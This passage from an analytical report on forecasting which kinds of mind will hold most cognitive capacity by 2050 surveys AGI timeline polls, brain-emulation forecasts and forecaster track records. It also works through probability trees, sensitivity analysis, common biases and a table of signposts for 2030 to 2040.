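| AI researchers, 2023 | The ability to build such machines for every occupation | 2116 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A general AI system that passes a set of tests | October 2032 |
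| AI Futures Project's respondents | AI better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 applies only if most of its expert panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 0.5) rather than 50%. The definition of AGI is also demanding, since the AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

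Asking what a panel will decide can also cause confusion. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an earlier report after readers objected to how it had presented one result. The question had asked what percentage of panelists would eventually choose each of three scenarios for 2030, which is different from asking how probable each scenario is. Someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance might still expect no panelists to choose it, because they will all be judging the same outcome.

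The gap between the AI researchers' two dates is hard to explain. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to economic deployment, which takes longer than developing the capability. But in AI Impacts' wording, both questions are about what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them. If machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation, so the two dates should be close together. Even with a single definition, asking for the year a milestone becomes 50% likely, instead of its probability by a given year, can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

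Most forecast dates have moved closer. The researchers' date of 2047 was 13 years earlier than the median from a survey one year before, and Caviola and Saad report that the Metaculus date fell from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025. Some of this movement may come from changes in who is forecasting, so *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks individual forecasters. It reports that three AI Futures researchers moved their dates later during 2025 and two of them moved theirs earlier again in 2026.

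Predicted AGI dates help with the capacity forecast mainly by indicating when machines could do tasks they can't do today. They don't give the number of machines or the kind of mind that will do the work.

### Will emulation come first?

One current forecast, Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), does compare routes. Its 434 forecasters give emulation a 1% chance of being the first route to human-level digital intelligence. Under the rules in an earlier version of the question, Metaculus' *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*, the emulated person must be sane and lasting, and must arrive before any other digital system that equals people at most or all core cognitive abilities. If neither exists by 2060, the question has no answer, so the 1% is conditional on at least one of them arriving by then.

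This 1% is much more relevant to cognitive capacity than the 15% in Caviola and Saad's survey, because it concerns ability instead of consciousness. It is still a forecast of what comes first. Other Metaculus questions come closer to the number of uploads:

- Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full* (2019) has a median of November 2073, with a range from 2042 to 2207. That is about 50 years earlier than the neuroscientists' median of 2125, but still after 2050.
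- If someone does emulate a human brain by 2100, forecasters expect that at most about 75,000 people will be uploaded in any five-year period. Their range runs from 302 to 15.7 million.
- They expect an hour of the first emulation's subjective time to cost about $7,600, with a range from $138 to $381,000. The median falls within the $870 to $10,900 estimated from today's hardware prices.
- A question by the user will_aldred (2024) gives a 1% chance of human mind uploading within five years of AGI. A related question asks how many digital people there will be five years after AGI, if there are any. The median is 375,000 and the top of the range is 377 million.

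The top of that last range is only a quarter of the 1.5 billion uploads needed to match the human population's work. The estimates of numbers and costs are weak evidence by themselves, since only 41 to 52 people contributed to the ones with a published count, and nobody will be able to check them for decades. But they agree with the memory and scanning arguments against uploads.

### How earlier experts thought AI would arrive

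In surveys from 2009 to 2013, experts predicted which research would lead to human-level AI, and we can now compare their answers with what happened. The most capable general systems today are large neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data with very fast chips. They don't yet match people at everything, so the comparison is provisional.

The earliest of these surveys questioned 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. *How long until human-level AI* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports that most favoured combining several approaches over relying on one technique. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* lists the other options, which included neural networks, evolutionary learning and a large hand-coded store of knowledge. None had much support. *How Long Till Human-Level AI* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that probability theory did best among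 them, and that a few respondents were very confident about robotics.

The respondents also doubted that money would help much. When asked to imagine $100 billion a year for AGI research, they moved their dates by only a few years, and several thought that so much money would slow progress. (A typing error changed the figure to $1 billion in some questionnaires.) Companies now spend roughly $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres, and progress has been fast. The respondents were probably imagining grants to researchers, though, whereas most of today's money buys hardware.

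One of them foresaw that advances in language processing might let a machine pass a third-grade school exam without being as intelligent as a third-grade child. The group's median estimate for when a machine would have an even chance of passing such an exam was 2030. Language models can now solve olympiad mathematics problems, so they have very likely reached that milestone early, though people still argue over how much understanding this shows.

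For *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), Sandberg and Bostrom polled 35 people at another conference. Of the 32 who said what the first human-level machine would be like, eight chose a brain emulation, 12 a design substantially inspired by biology and 12 something completely artificial. They note that this is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. When they asked for a milestone that would show human-level AI was at most five years away, eight of the 24 answers mentioned emulation or uploading, usually of an animal such as a mouse, dog or monkey. In the fifteen years since, AI has advanced without reaching any of those emulation milestones.

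It is unclear which of the three answers today's systems support. A neural network takes its basic idea from biology, but training and running a language model have little in common with how a brain develops, so a judge could reasonably side with either of the 12-person groups.

The largest of these surveys was Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013 they contacted four groups: people at a conference on the philosophy of AI, people at conferences on general AI, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited AI authors. They received 170 responses from about 550 invitations. Respondents could tick any number of 17 options, and these are some of the results:

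| Approach that might contribute most | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Algorithms from computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Embodied systems | 34.9% |
| Completely unknown methods | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
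| Robotics | 4.1% |

Neural networks, hardware and data came fourth, fifth and sixth. These three received 24% of all the ticks, compared with the 18% (3/17) expected from random ticking, so the experts did slightly better than chance at picking out the ingredients of today's systems. The shares for the 17 options add up to 473.5%, which means the average person ticked nearly five. The wording also seems to have mattered, since more than eight times as many people ticked "embodied systems" as "robotics".

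On emulation, 46% of respondents from the general AI conferences chose it, but none of the 29 most cited authors did. So far the most cited authors look right. This is one result from a small group, but it suggests asking people who build working systems about routes, as well as people committed to a particular goal.

### The record over 20 years or more

Very few long-range forecasts about AI are old enough to check. Müller and Bostrom reprint one from 1972, when Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take computers to show adult human-level intelligence. The results were 1 for 10 years, 17 for 20 years, 19 for 50 years and 25 for more than 50 years. Müller and Bostrom label these as percentages, but they total 62, so they may be numbers of people. Either way, about 60% of those who chose a period expected success by 2022, and they were too early.

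Müller and Bostrom also say that predictions about AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, whenever people make them. They cite work by Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and a colleague. In an earlier paper from 2012, Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it roughly 15 to 25 years away, and experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts.

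Recent forecasts only partly fit that pattern. If the date had kept receding, the wait would have stayed the same. Sandberg and Bostrom's respondents gave a median of 2050, which was 39 years away, and Müller and Bostrom's gave 2040, about 27 years away. The AI researchers' date of 2047 was 24 years away in 2023, and the Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 was also 24 years away in 2026. But the wait in Metaculus's forecast has fallen from 33 years to six since 2022.

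The best-known check of long-range technology forecasts covers 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. Richard Albright reported in 2002 that, according to judges, fewer than half had arrived on time, though about 80% of those in computing and communications had. A tally like this depends on how generously the judges read each prediction, and it treats a forecaster who was 60% confident the same as one who was 95% confident.

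Scoring probabilities avoids the second problem. The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is

score = (probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Sandberg and Bostrom's poll included one question that allowed this, about whether IBM's Watson computer would beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* a month later. The median answer was 64.5%. Watson won, which gives a score of 0.126, compared with 0.25 for a guess of 50%. But an answer about next month's quiz show is hardly a test of someone's forecast for 2050.

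In 2023, Philip Tetlock and colleagues published a rare study of long-range probability forecasts. They scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. Expertise seems to help over decades in some subjects but not others, so it is risky to assume that it helps with AI.

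In 2013, Shannon Fye and colleagues compared technology forecasts made by different methods. Quantitative methods gave more accurate dates, while experts' predictions were the most likely to come true eventually. Accuracy fell as forecasts extended further into the future. Luke Muehlhauser, reviewing the research for Open Philanthropy in 2019, found that most old forecasts were too vague to score, rarely stated probabilities, and had no simple baseline to compare them with. He concluded that they reveal little about how well careful people could forecast ten or more years ahead.

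Quantitative methods can fail badly too, as AI Impacts' 2016 projection of computing hardware did within ten years. The AI Futures Project's survey did better in its first year. Its combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. That is some reason to trust these forecasters on benchmarks a year ahead, but their forecast of 2030 for AI that beats people at every cognitive task also depends on how well benchmark scores reflect real work.

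### Correcting for who answered

The choice of respondents can change a survey's result more than any statistical adjustment. At a 2006 conference that included many prominent AI researchers, 41% of voters said machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. Three years later, at the conference on general AI, the median estimate of when machines would have an even chance of passing the Turing test, a test of humanlike conversation, was 2040. Goertzel and colleagues are generous in saying that the two surveys broadly agree.

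Müller and Bostrom's combined median date for AI that can do most professions was also 2040. Three of their four groups gave 2048 or 2050, but the fourth, enthusiasts from the general AI conferences, gave 2040 and supplied 72 of the 170 responses. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) criticises the survey for including only 29 leading AI experts.

A forecaster can reweight the groups to correct for their different response rates. About 65% of the people invited from the general AI conferences responded, compared with 29% of the most cited authors and 10% of the Greek association. Weighting each group by the number invited reduces support for emulation from 29% to about 24%. Counting only the most cited authors reduces it to zero, so the choice of whom to count as an expert affects the result far more than the weighting does.

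In Caviola and Saad's survey, the median chance of a digital mind by 2040 was 50.5% among digital minds researchers, 50% among AI specialists, 35% among philosophers and other academics, and 15% among professional forecasters. The simple average of these four medians is 38%, close to the survey's overall median of 40%. If the forecasters get half the weight because predicting is their job, the average falls to 30%. But the survey included only seven forecasters, so replacing two or three of them could have changed their median considerably.

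Reweighting can't correct for people who never took part, but a forecaster can guess what they would have said. Suppose half of all relevant experts would have ignored Caviola and Saad's invitation because they found the subject far-fetched, and would have given a 10% chance by 2040. The corrected figure is then 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10%, or 25%. The guess is crude, but without it the forecaster is assuming that the missing experts agree with those who took part.

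### How much weight, and how wide a range

Several surveys with similar results are worth less than they seem if they question the same communities or if respondents have read each other's forecasts. If n surveys have errors with an average correlation of r, they are worth about

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. Five surveys with a correlation of 0.6 are worth about one and a half.

A forecaster can take a weighted average of the experts' estimate and one based on other evidence, such as trends in chips and time horizons. Suppose the other evidence suggests an 80% chance of AGI by 2050 (an invented number), while the Forecasting Research Institute's panel implies 40%. Giving the panel a quarter of the weight produces 70%, and giving it half produces 60%. No study shows what the weight should be. For dates, between a quarter and a half seems reasonable, because experts know a great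 deal about the subject but their answers change so much with the wording of the question. The forecaster should report the results for both weights.

Expert opinion deserves more weight on whether emulation will come first, because none of the three groups asked (Metaculus forecasters, neuroscientists and the most cited AI authors) gives much support to an early human upload, despite their different backgrounds and the different questions they answered. It deserves very little weight on what share of cognitive capacity each kind of mind will hold, because nobody has asked experts about that.

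The ranges around expert dates should also be wider. The AI researchers' median moved 13 years between two surveys a year apart, and a change of wording can move it by another 10 to 15. If these errors are independent, they combine to √(13² + 12.5²), or about 18 years. A sensible minimum range around the researchers' date of 2047 is 2029 to 2065, before allowing for any misunderstanding they share. Part of the 13-year move probably reflected real progress, but more such surprises will come before 2050.

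Widening a probability means moving it away from 0% or 100%. Albright's results suggest doing this more for brain scanning, implants and genetics than for computing, where "very likely" innovations arrived on time much more often. Suppose experts gave uploads a 1% chance of holding the largest share of capacity, and there is a 10% chance they have misunderstood something so basic that all seven categories are equally likely. The widened figure is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 1/7, or 2.3%. The same formula would give extraterrestrial minds at least 1.4%, which is several times the upper limit implied by 5,000 years of written history without an open arrival. It should therefore be used only where the main uncertainty is about technology.

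## Combining the judgements into probabilities

A forecaster can combine separate judgements about software, chips and rival designs with a probability tree, a series of questions in which each assumes a particular answer to the one before. Three are enough here:

1. **Capable AI:** will AI that can do most cognitive work exist by the end of 2045?
2. **Machine majority:** if so, will machines hold more than half of cognitive capacity at the end of 2050?
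3. **Leading form:** if so, which kind of machine mind will hold the largest part?

"Most cognitive work" means more than half of the fixed set of tasks, weighted by the time people now spend on them. The 2045 deadline leaves five years before 2050 for the software to spread to enough chips. "Machines" covers foundation-model systems, embodied minds, uploads and artificial alien minds. The remaining probability goes to unenhanced humans and hybrids.

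A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another is true. The rule for combining two steps is

P(capable AI and machine majority) = P(capable AI) × P(machine majority, given capable AI)

If capable AI exists in 900 of 1,000 imagined futures, and machines gain a majority in 90% of those 900, then machines have a majority in 810. The other 190 consist of 100 futures without capable AI and 90 in which it exists but machines don't gain a majority, perhaps because of a ban or a shortage of chips.

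### Two imaginary assessors

Assessor A expects recent trends in AI to continue long enough to produce capable AI. Assessor B thinks weak judgement and the inability to learn on the job will probably hold AI back. All their numbers are invented to illustrate the method. However, B's 0.35 for capable AI is close to the 40% by 2050 that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel implies for a more demanding definition.

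A gives artificial alien minds 0.30 of the machine branch because capable AI would have years to search for new designs. B expects capable AI to arrive later, if at all, so gives them 0.15. B also gives embodied minds a little more than A does, in case the missing abilities have to come from physical experience.

| Outcome | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Machines hold over half | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% | 0.35 × 0.7 = 24.5% |
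| Foundation-model systems lead | 0.81 × 0.60 = 48.6% | 0.245 × 0.70 = 17.2% |
| Artificial alien minds lead | 0.81 × 0.30 = 24.3% | 0.245 × 0.15 = 3.7% |
| Embodied minds lead | 0.81 × 0.07 = 5.7% | 0.245 × 0.12 = 2.9% |
| Uploads lead | 0.81 × 0.03 = 2.4% | 0.245 × 0.03 = 0.7% |
| Humans and hybrids | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19% | 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.3 = 75.5% |

Nearly all of the probability in the last row goes to unenhanced humans. If hybrids get 1% of it, their chance of leading is 0.2% in A's forecast and 0.8% in B's.

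Extraterrestrial minds need a separate entry because their chances barely depend on human progress in AI. The earlier calculation gave an upper figure of about one in 2,100, or 0.05%. To keep the total at 100%, both assessors multiply every other entry by 0.9995, which changes none of them by more than 0.04 percentage points. Even the much looser limit of 0.5% would lower A's 48.6% to 48.4%.

The tree slightly overstates the machine forms' chances of having the largest single share. Suppose foundation-model systems hold 30% of capacity, artificial alien minds 24% and humans 46%. The machines together have a majority, but humans are the largest category. If A thinks this happens in 5% of the futures with a machine majority, about four percentage points of probability move from the machine forms to humans.

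The original question was also whether the leading category would hold more than half of cognitive capacity by itself, which takes one more multiplication to estimate. If A gives foundation-model systems an 80% chance of a majority in the futures where they lead, their overall chance of a majority is 0.486 × 0.8, or 39%.

### Does multiplying several steps bias the answer?

Carlsmith used the same method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power against their designers' wishes. He multiplied six conditional probabilities:

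0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

He later raised his estimate to more than 10%. He also discussed three worries about the method, all of which apply to the tree for 2050.

People may not adjust enough for the earlier steps being true, and at worst they treat dependent steps as independent. For example, B might use the overall probability of a machine majority, 24.5%, instead of the probability given capable AI, 70%. Multiplying 0.35 by 0.245 gives 8.6%, about a third of the correct figure. To catch this mistake, B can describe a world in which capable AI already exists in 2045, then estimate the chance of a machine majority in that world. If the estimate is no higher than it was without the description, B has probably ignored the condition.

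Averaging can hide the same kind of dependence. In 2023, a group of superforecasters reviewed Carlsmith's argument, and their combined estimates for the six steps were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. These multiply to 0.2%, but the group's combined estimate that all six were true was 1%, about five times higher, probably because people who gave a high answer at one step tended to give high answers at others. The effect is much smaller for A and B. Averaging their inputs gives a 50% chance of a machine majority (0.625 × 0.8), while averaging their final answers gives 53%. It is still safer for each assessor to finish a tree before anyone averages the answers.

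Adding steps may also push the result down, because people are reluctant to give any step a very high probability. Ten steps at 0.8 each multiply to 11%, even for someone who would have given the conclusion 50% if asked directly. As a partial check, Carlsmith restated his argument with fewer steps, and also as the chance that things would go well. But he points out that a direct estimate can hide how many separate things must all happen.

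Short trees are also less work. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people to build trees of events that would change those people's estimates of the risk from AI. They concluded that using fewer events in each tree would usually be more efficient. They also warn that combining low probabilities, distant dates and conditions made their forecasting tasks unusually hard.

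The last worry is that the conclusion can be true even if one of the steps is false. Carlsmith thought catastrophes outside his six steps might add a percentage point or two. In the tree for 2050, capable AI might miss the 2045 deadline, arrive in 2047 and spread within three years on chips that companies already had. If B gives machines a 5% chance of a majority in the futures without capable AI by 2045, the total probability of a machine majority rises by 0.65 × 0.05, or about 3.3 percentage points.

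### Which inputs matter most

A sensitivity analysis varies one input at a time and records how much the answer changes. Replacing one forecaster's inputs with another's in the same way also shows which inputs cause their disagreement.

| Change to A's inputs | Foundation-model systems | Artificial alien minds | Humans and hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 24.3% | 19% |
| Capable AI: 0.9 to 0.35 | 18.9% | 9.5% | 68.5% |
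| Machine majority: 0.9 to 0.7 | 37.8% | 18.9% | 37% |
| Leading form: B's split | 56.7% | 12.2% | 19% |

For foundation-model systems, capable AI has the largest effect, at about 30 points, followed by machine majority at 11 and the split between forms at 8. Putting A's inputs into B's tree gives the same order, with changes of 27, 5 and 2.5 points. For artificial alien minds, however, the split matters more than machine majority, so the ranking depends on which result the forecaster cares about.

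The ranking also depends on how far apart the assessors are on each judgement. In A's tree, capable AI and machine majority have the same effect per point, because A gives both 0.9. Capable AI ranks first for A only because the assessors differ by 55 points on it and by 20 on machine majority. In B's tree, capable AI also has twice as much effect per point as machine majority.

Swapping inputs can't reveal a mistake that both assessors make. Both give uploads 0.03, so the swap makes the estimate for uploads look settled. If assessor A raised that input to 0.10 and reduced the other forms in proportion, uploads would rise from 2.4% to 8.1% and foundation-model systems would fall to 45.1%. The evidence on scanning and memory suggests that 0.03 is already on the high side.

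Changing one input at a time also understates the total uncertainty, since several inputs can be wrong in the same direction. Carlsmith's overall probability of 5% fell to about 1% when he used low estimates for his steps and rose to about 40% when he used high ones.

### Changing the definitions

Changing the measure of capacity can also change a forecast, even when the assessor's beliefs about the world stay the same. Suppose B measures capacity in raw operations instead of human-hours of skilled work, and counts a brain as 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. B then only has to judge whether the world's AI chips will perform more operations per second than its brains by 2050.

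B gives this a 90% chance if capable AI exists by 2045. Without capable AI, B still gives it 70%, because the chips would pass the brains in about 2044 even if spending stayed flat, as long as chips kept improving at their recent rate. The chance of a machine majority is then

0.35 × 0.9 + 0.65 × 0.7 = 77%

B could also switch from the removal rule for hybrids to the whole-system rule, which credits hybrids with everything their linked machines do. Suppose that in 10% of the futures with a machine majority, people with implants are linked to so many of the machines that hybrids lead under the whole-system rule. B's split between machine forms stays the same throughout the table.

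| Leading form in B's forecast | Human-hours, removal rule | Operations, removal rule | Operations, whole-system rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation-model systems | 17.2% | 53.9% | 48.5% |
| Artificial alien minds | 3.7% | 11.6% | 10.4% |
| Embodied minds | 2.9% | 9.2% | 8.3% |
| Uploads | 0.7% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Humans and hybrids | 75.5% | 23% | 30.7% |

Changing the unit raises the probability of foundation-model systems by 37 points, more than changing any factual assumption in B's sensitivity analysis. The hybrid rule matters much less, because B doesn't expect many people to have implants.

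Measuring capacity in raw operations also removes most of the disagreement between the assessors, because they disagree mainly about software, which this unit leaves out. If A gives the chips a 98% chance of passing the brains when there is capable AI and a 70% chance when there isn't, machines have a 95% chance of holding a majority and foundation-model systems have a 57% chance of leading. The gap between A and B on foundation-model systems then shrinks from 31 points to 3.

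Some choices, such as how many FLOP/s to count for a brain, involve both definitions and facts. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s per brain, B might give the chips a 50% chance of passing the brains if capable AI is developed and 15% if it isn't, which would lower the machines' total from 77% to 27%. Better neuroscience could narrow the range of estimates for the brain, but no experiment can show that operations are the right unit.

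Surveys of AI researchers show a similar mixture. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave very different dates for two definitions of human-level AI, but the dates also changed between surveys. Sarma and colleagues report that the later date moved forward 48 years, from 2164 in the previous year's survey to 2116 in the 2023 survey. Assessors should therefore agree on a unit before they argue about facts, and report a separate forecast for each unit they consider reasonable.

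### Errors to look for in a finished forecast

The easiest error to make with a list of future minds is to leave out the kind that leads now. If B left out humans and hybrids and rescaled the rest to 100%, foundation-model systems would rise from 17% to 70%. But 70% is their chance of leading if machines hold a majority, which B thinks is unlikely. Readers may not notice the omission. In Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* experiments, people barely noticed when causes of car trouble were missing. The simplest check is whether the list includes the kind of mind that would lead if every new technology failed.

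A vivid scenario can also seem more likely than the broader one that contains it. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, psychologists put one of two questions to participants, most of whom were professional analysts. Some were asked how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others were asked how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. The typical estimates were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for both events, even though relations are suspended in every future where both happen. No individual contradicted himself, since each group saw only one version. The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine by supplying a reason for it.

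A forecaster could make the same error with a story in which AI agents invent a new kind of mind in 2036, a chip maker adopts it and it does most of the world's thinking by 2050. The story can't be more likely than the broader claim that an artificial alien mind leads in 2050. To spot the error, a forecaster can write each detailed scenario under the broader one that contains it and check that its probability is no higher.

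Thinking in counts rather than percentages also helps. The same psychologists asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. About 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the narrower group. When the psychologists asked instead how many out of 100 men fit each description, only 25% did.

A remainder category can receive too much probability if the forecaster splits it into many entries. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* reports that people's estimates lean towards equal probabilities across the listed options. The researchers suspect that people start with equal probabilities and then adjust too little. Knowing the subject reduced the bias, but even top experts in decision analysis showed it. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman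 (2025) tested 603 Americans in a partial repeat of a 2003 study of this effect. They found it in most scenarios, though it was weaker than in the original.

Suppose A believes artificial alien minds have a 30% chance of leading the machine branch, but A's answers fall halfway between that belief and equal shares. With four machine forms on the list, an equal share is 25%, so A would give artificial alien minds 27.5%. If A replaced that entry with five speculative designs, the list would have eight entries, each with an equal share of 12.5%. The five designs' shares would add up to 62.5%, so A would give them about 46% in total.

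Adding up the probabilities of different routes can cause a similar problem even without this bias. The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* treats it as the reverse of the problem with long chains of steps. If ten designs each have a 1% chance but the forecaster never assigns less than 3%, the total comes to 30% instead of 10%.

A forecaster can test for both problems by estimating the remainder twice, once as a single entry and once in pieces. If the totals differ, the earlier base rate of 18–24% for a new design spreading by 2050 can help the forecaster choose between them. A's overall 24% for artificial alien minds is at the top of that range, even though that outcome also requires the new design to win the largest share. A therefore needs a specific reason for an estimate this high, such as AI making the search for new designs much faster.

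## Choosing observations that would change the forecast

Assessors A and B differ by 55 percentage points on whether capable AI will exist by the end of 2045. Earlier events could bring them closer together, but only events that are more probable in one kind of future than in the other. The likelihood ratio measures the difference:

likelihood ratio = probability of the observation if the scenario is true ÷ its probability if the scenario is false

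To use the likelihood ratio, a forecaster first converts the probability of a scenario into odds, the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. Multiplying these odds by the ratio gives the new odds, which are unchanged if the ratio is 1.

*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a book for CIA analysts, gives the example of a fever. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness they have, because many illnesses cause fever.

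### Why impressive news often changes little

Suppose an AI system sets another record on a coding benchmark. B expects weak judgement and the inability to learn on the job to hold AI back, but neither would prevent records on coding tests. B might give the new record a 95% chance if capable AI is coming by 2045 and 90% if it isn't. The ratio is 1.06, so B's probability of capable AI by 2045 rises from 35% to 36%.

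Disappointing news can be just as uninformative. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the organisation tried six models on real tasks from its own work in November 2026. None met its standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its capabilities index. A failure in 2026 is likely whether or not capable AI arrives by 2045.

A pass by 2030 would be more informative. If B gives it a 70% chance in futures with capable AI and 20% in the others, the ratio is 3.5, and a pass would raise B's estimate from 35% to 65%. If no model passed, the ratio would be 30 ÷ 80, or 0.375, and the estimate would fall to 17%.

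The same evidence can also move two people by different amounts, even when both use it correctly. A likelihood ratio of 3 raises one person's probability from 35% to 62% and another's from 90% to 96%. When METR reported that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled, many readers revised their forecasts heavily, but Zvi Mowshowitz made only minor changes. He argued that anyone who needed a major revision had probably made an earlier mistake, because people inside the AI companies had already been saying much the same. He may be right about those readers, but a large revision doesn't prove an earlier error.

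### A mouse that learns

Suppose an assessor gives uploads a 2% chance of holding the largest share of cognitive capacity in 2050. Then, before the end of 2040, a laboratory emulates a mouse, and the emulation learns as the original mouse did. The assessor had judged this result ten times more likely in futures where uploads come to lead than in futures where they don't.

Uploads lead in 20 of 1,000 imagined futures, or 2%. If the mouse appears by 2040 in half of those 20 futures (10) and in 5% of the other 980 (49), uploads lead in 10 of the 59 futures with the mouse, so seeing it would raise the estimate to 17%. If 2040 passes without the mouse, uploads lead in 10 of the remaining 941 futures, and the estimate falls to 1.1%.

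The ratio of 10 is a judgement, so the assessor should try others. A ratio of 5 gives 9%, and a ratio of 20 gives 29%.

The ratio also depends on how the laboratory achieved the result. If advanced AI designed the experiments, traced the neurons and wrote the model, the mouse is much less surprising in futures where uploads never matter, because the same AI could already be doing the work uploads might have done. The ratio might then be only 2, which would raise the estimate from 2% to about 4%. The assessor should write down both ratios beforehand, because it is tempting to choose the larger one after an exciting result.

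Related observations can be counted twice. A laboratory would probably have to map a mouse's whole brain before emulating it, so the emulation's likelihood ratio of 10 already includes the map's ratio of 3. Once the assessor has counted the map, the emulation multiplies the odds by only another 10 ÷ 3, or 3.3. Multiplying by the full 10 would wrongly raise the probability of uploads to 38%.

### Signposts for 2030, 2035 and 2040

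A signpost is an observation, named in advance, that would be clearly more likely under one scenario than under another. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* in Heuer's book recommends a grid with the scenarios across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst takes one piece of evidence at a time, judges how well it fits each scenario, and deletes it if it fits them all equally well.

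The best signposts also have a reasonable chance of happening. The emulated mouse would change the forecast a lot, but the assessor gives it only a 5.9% chance. McCaslin and colleagues combined the size of a possible change with its probability in a measure called "value of information". In the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of their work, questions from expert interviews that would resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular questions on forecasting sites. A popular question about brain emulation scored 0.23% of the maximum, compared with 6.34% for the best interview question. Only eight forecasters supplied the ratings, and they were predicting human extinction from AI, so the scores themselves don't carry over to a forecast of cognitive capacity.

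The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggests that no signpost for 2030 will settle the main disagreement. It describes eight weeks of discussion between 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The two groups expected one of their best questions for 2030 to close only about 5% of the gap between them. Both put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at about 90%, but their median dates for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future were 2045 and 2450. So a list of signposts should cover how widely people use AI as well as what it can do.

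The thresholds in this table are illustrations.

| Form | By end of | Observation | Public source | Counts against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation-model systems | 2030 | Best public model's 80% time horizon is still under 8 hours | METR's time-horizon page | Foundation-model systems leading |
| Foundation-model systems | 2035 | No public model meets an employee standard on real work | Epoch AI's reports | Foundation-model systems leading |
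| Embodied minds | 2030 | Robots complete 80% of 50 unfamiliar household tasks without new data, and lose more ability without robot experience than without web data | Robotics papers that outsiders have replicated | Foundation-model systems leading |
| Embodied minds | 2035 | Manufacturers ship fewer than 2.4 million humanoids that year | Omdia's annual estimate | Embodied minds leading |
| Uploads | 2035 | No model predicts unseen zebrafish brain activity with 80% of the accuracy of a repeat recording | The larval zebrafish benchmark | Uploads leading |
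| Uploads | 2040 | No emulated mouse learns new tasks within 20% of its original's recorded pace | Papers with open code and recordings | Uploads leading |
| Hybrid minds | 2030 | Fewer than 2,000 people have an implanted brain-computer interface | Trial registers and company reports | Hybrids leading |
| Hybrid minds | 2035 | Implant users score 20% higher on reasoning tests than they do with the same software on a screen | Results in trial registers | Unenhanced humans leading |
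| Alien minds, artificial | 2035 | The top model on the Epoch Capabilities Index does most of its thinking without a large network trained on broad data | The index and the developer's technical report | Foundation-model systems leading |
| Alien minds, artificial | 2040 | No such design is in the index's top 20 | The same | Artificial alien minds leading |
| Alien minds, extraterrestrial | 2035 | Two independent teams confirm an alien machine in the solar system | Astronomy journals | Every form from Earth leading |
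| Alien minds, extraterrestrial | 2040 | A full search of the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter's images finds no artefact | NASA's image archive | Extraterrestrial minds leading, but only slightly |
| Unenhanced humans | 2030 | The chip stock grows less than 1.3x a year for two years running | Epoch AI's chip sales data | A machine majority |
| Unenhanced humans | 2035 | AI developers' revenue exceeds 5% of world output | Company accounts and World Bank data | Unenhanced humans leading |
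| Unenhanced humans | 2040 | Countries with 90% of AI chips have enforced a cap on them for three years | Treaty texts and Epoch AI's chip import data | A machine majority |

The thresholds for humanoids and implants are based on the growth needed to reach a billion of either by 2050. For each observation, the opposite result would shift the forecast the other way, though often by a different amount. For example, if robots failed the household test in 2030, the forecast would shift only slightly away from embodied minds, because robots would still have 20 years to improve.

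The chip signpost reacts slowly because the stock keeps growing even when sales are flat. If sales reached 29 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and then stopped rising, the stock would still grow about 1.6-fold in 2027 and 1.4-fold in 2028. Growth wouldn't fall below 1.3-fold until 2029. Most of Epoch AI's estimates have ranges spanning a factor of about two, so a small change in a single year may be an error in the data. The database also doesn't subtract retired chips, which will matter more as today's chips wear out.

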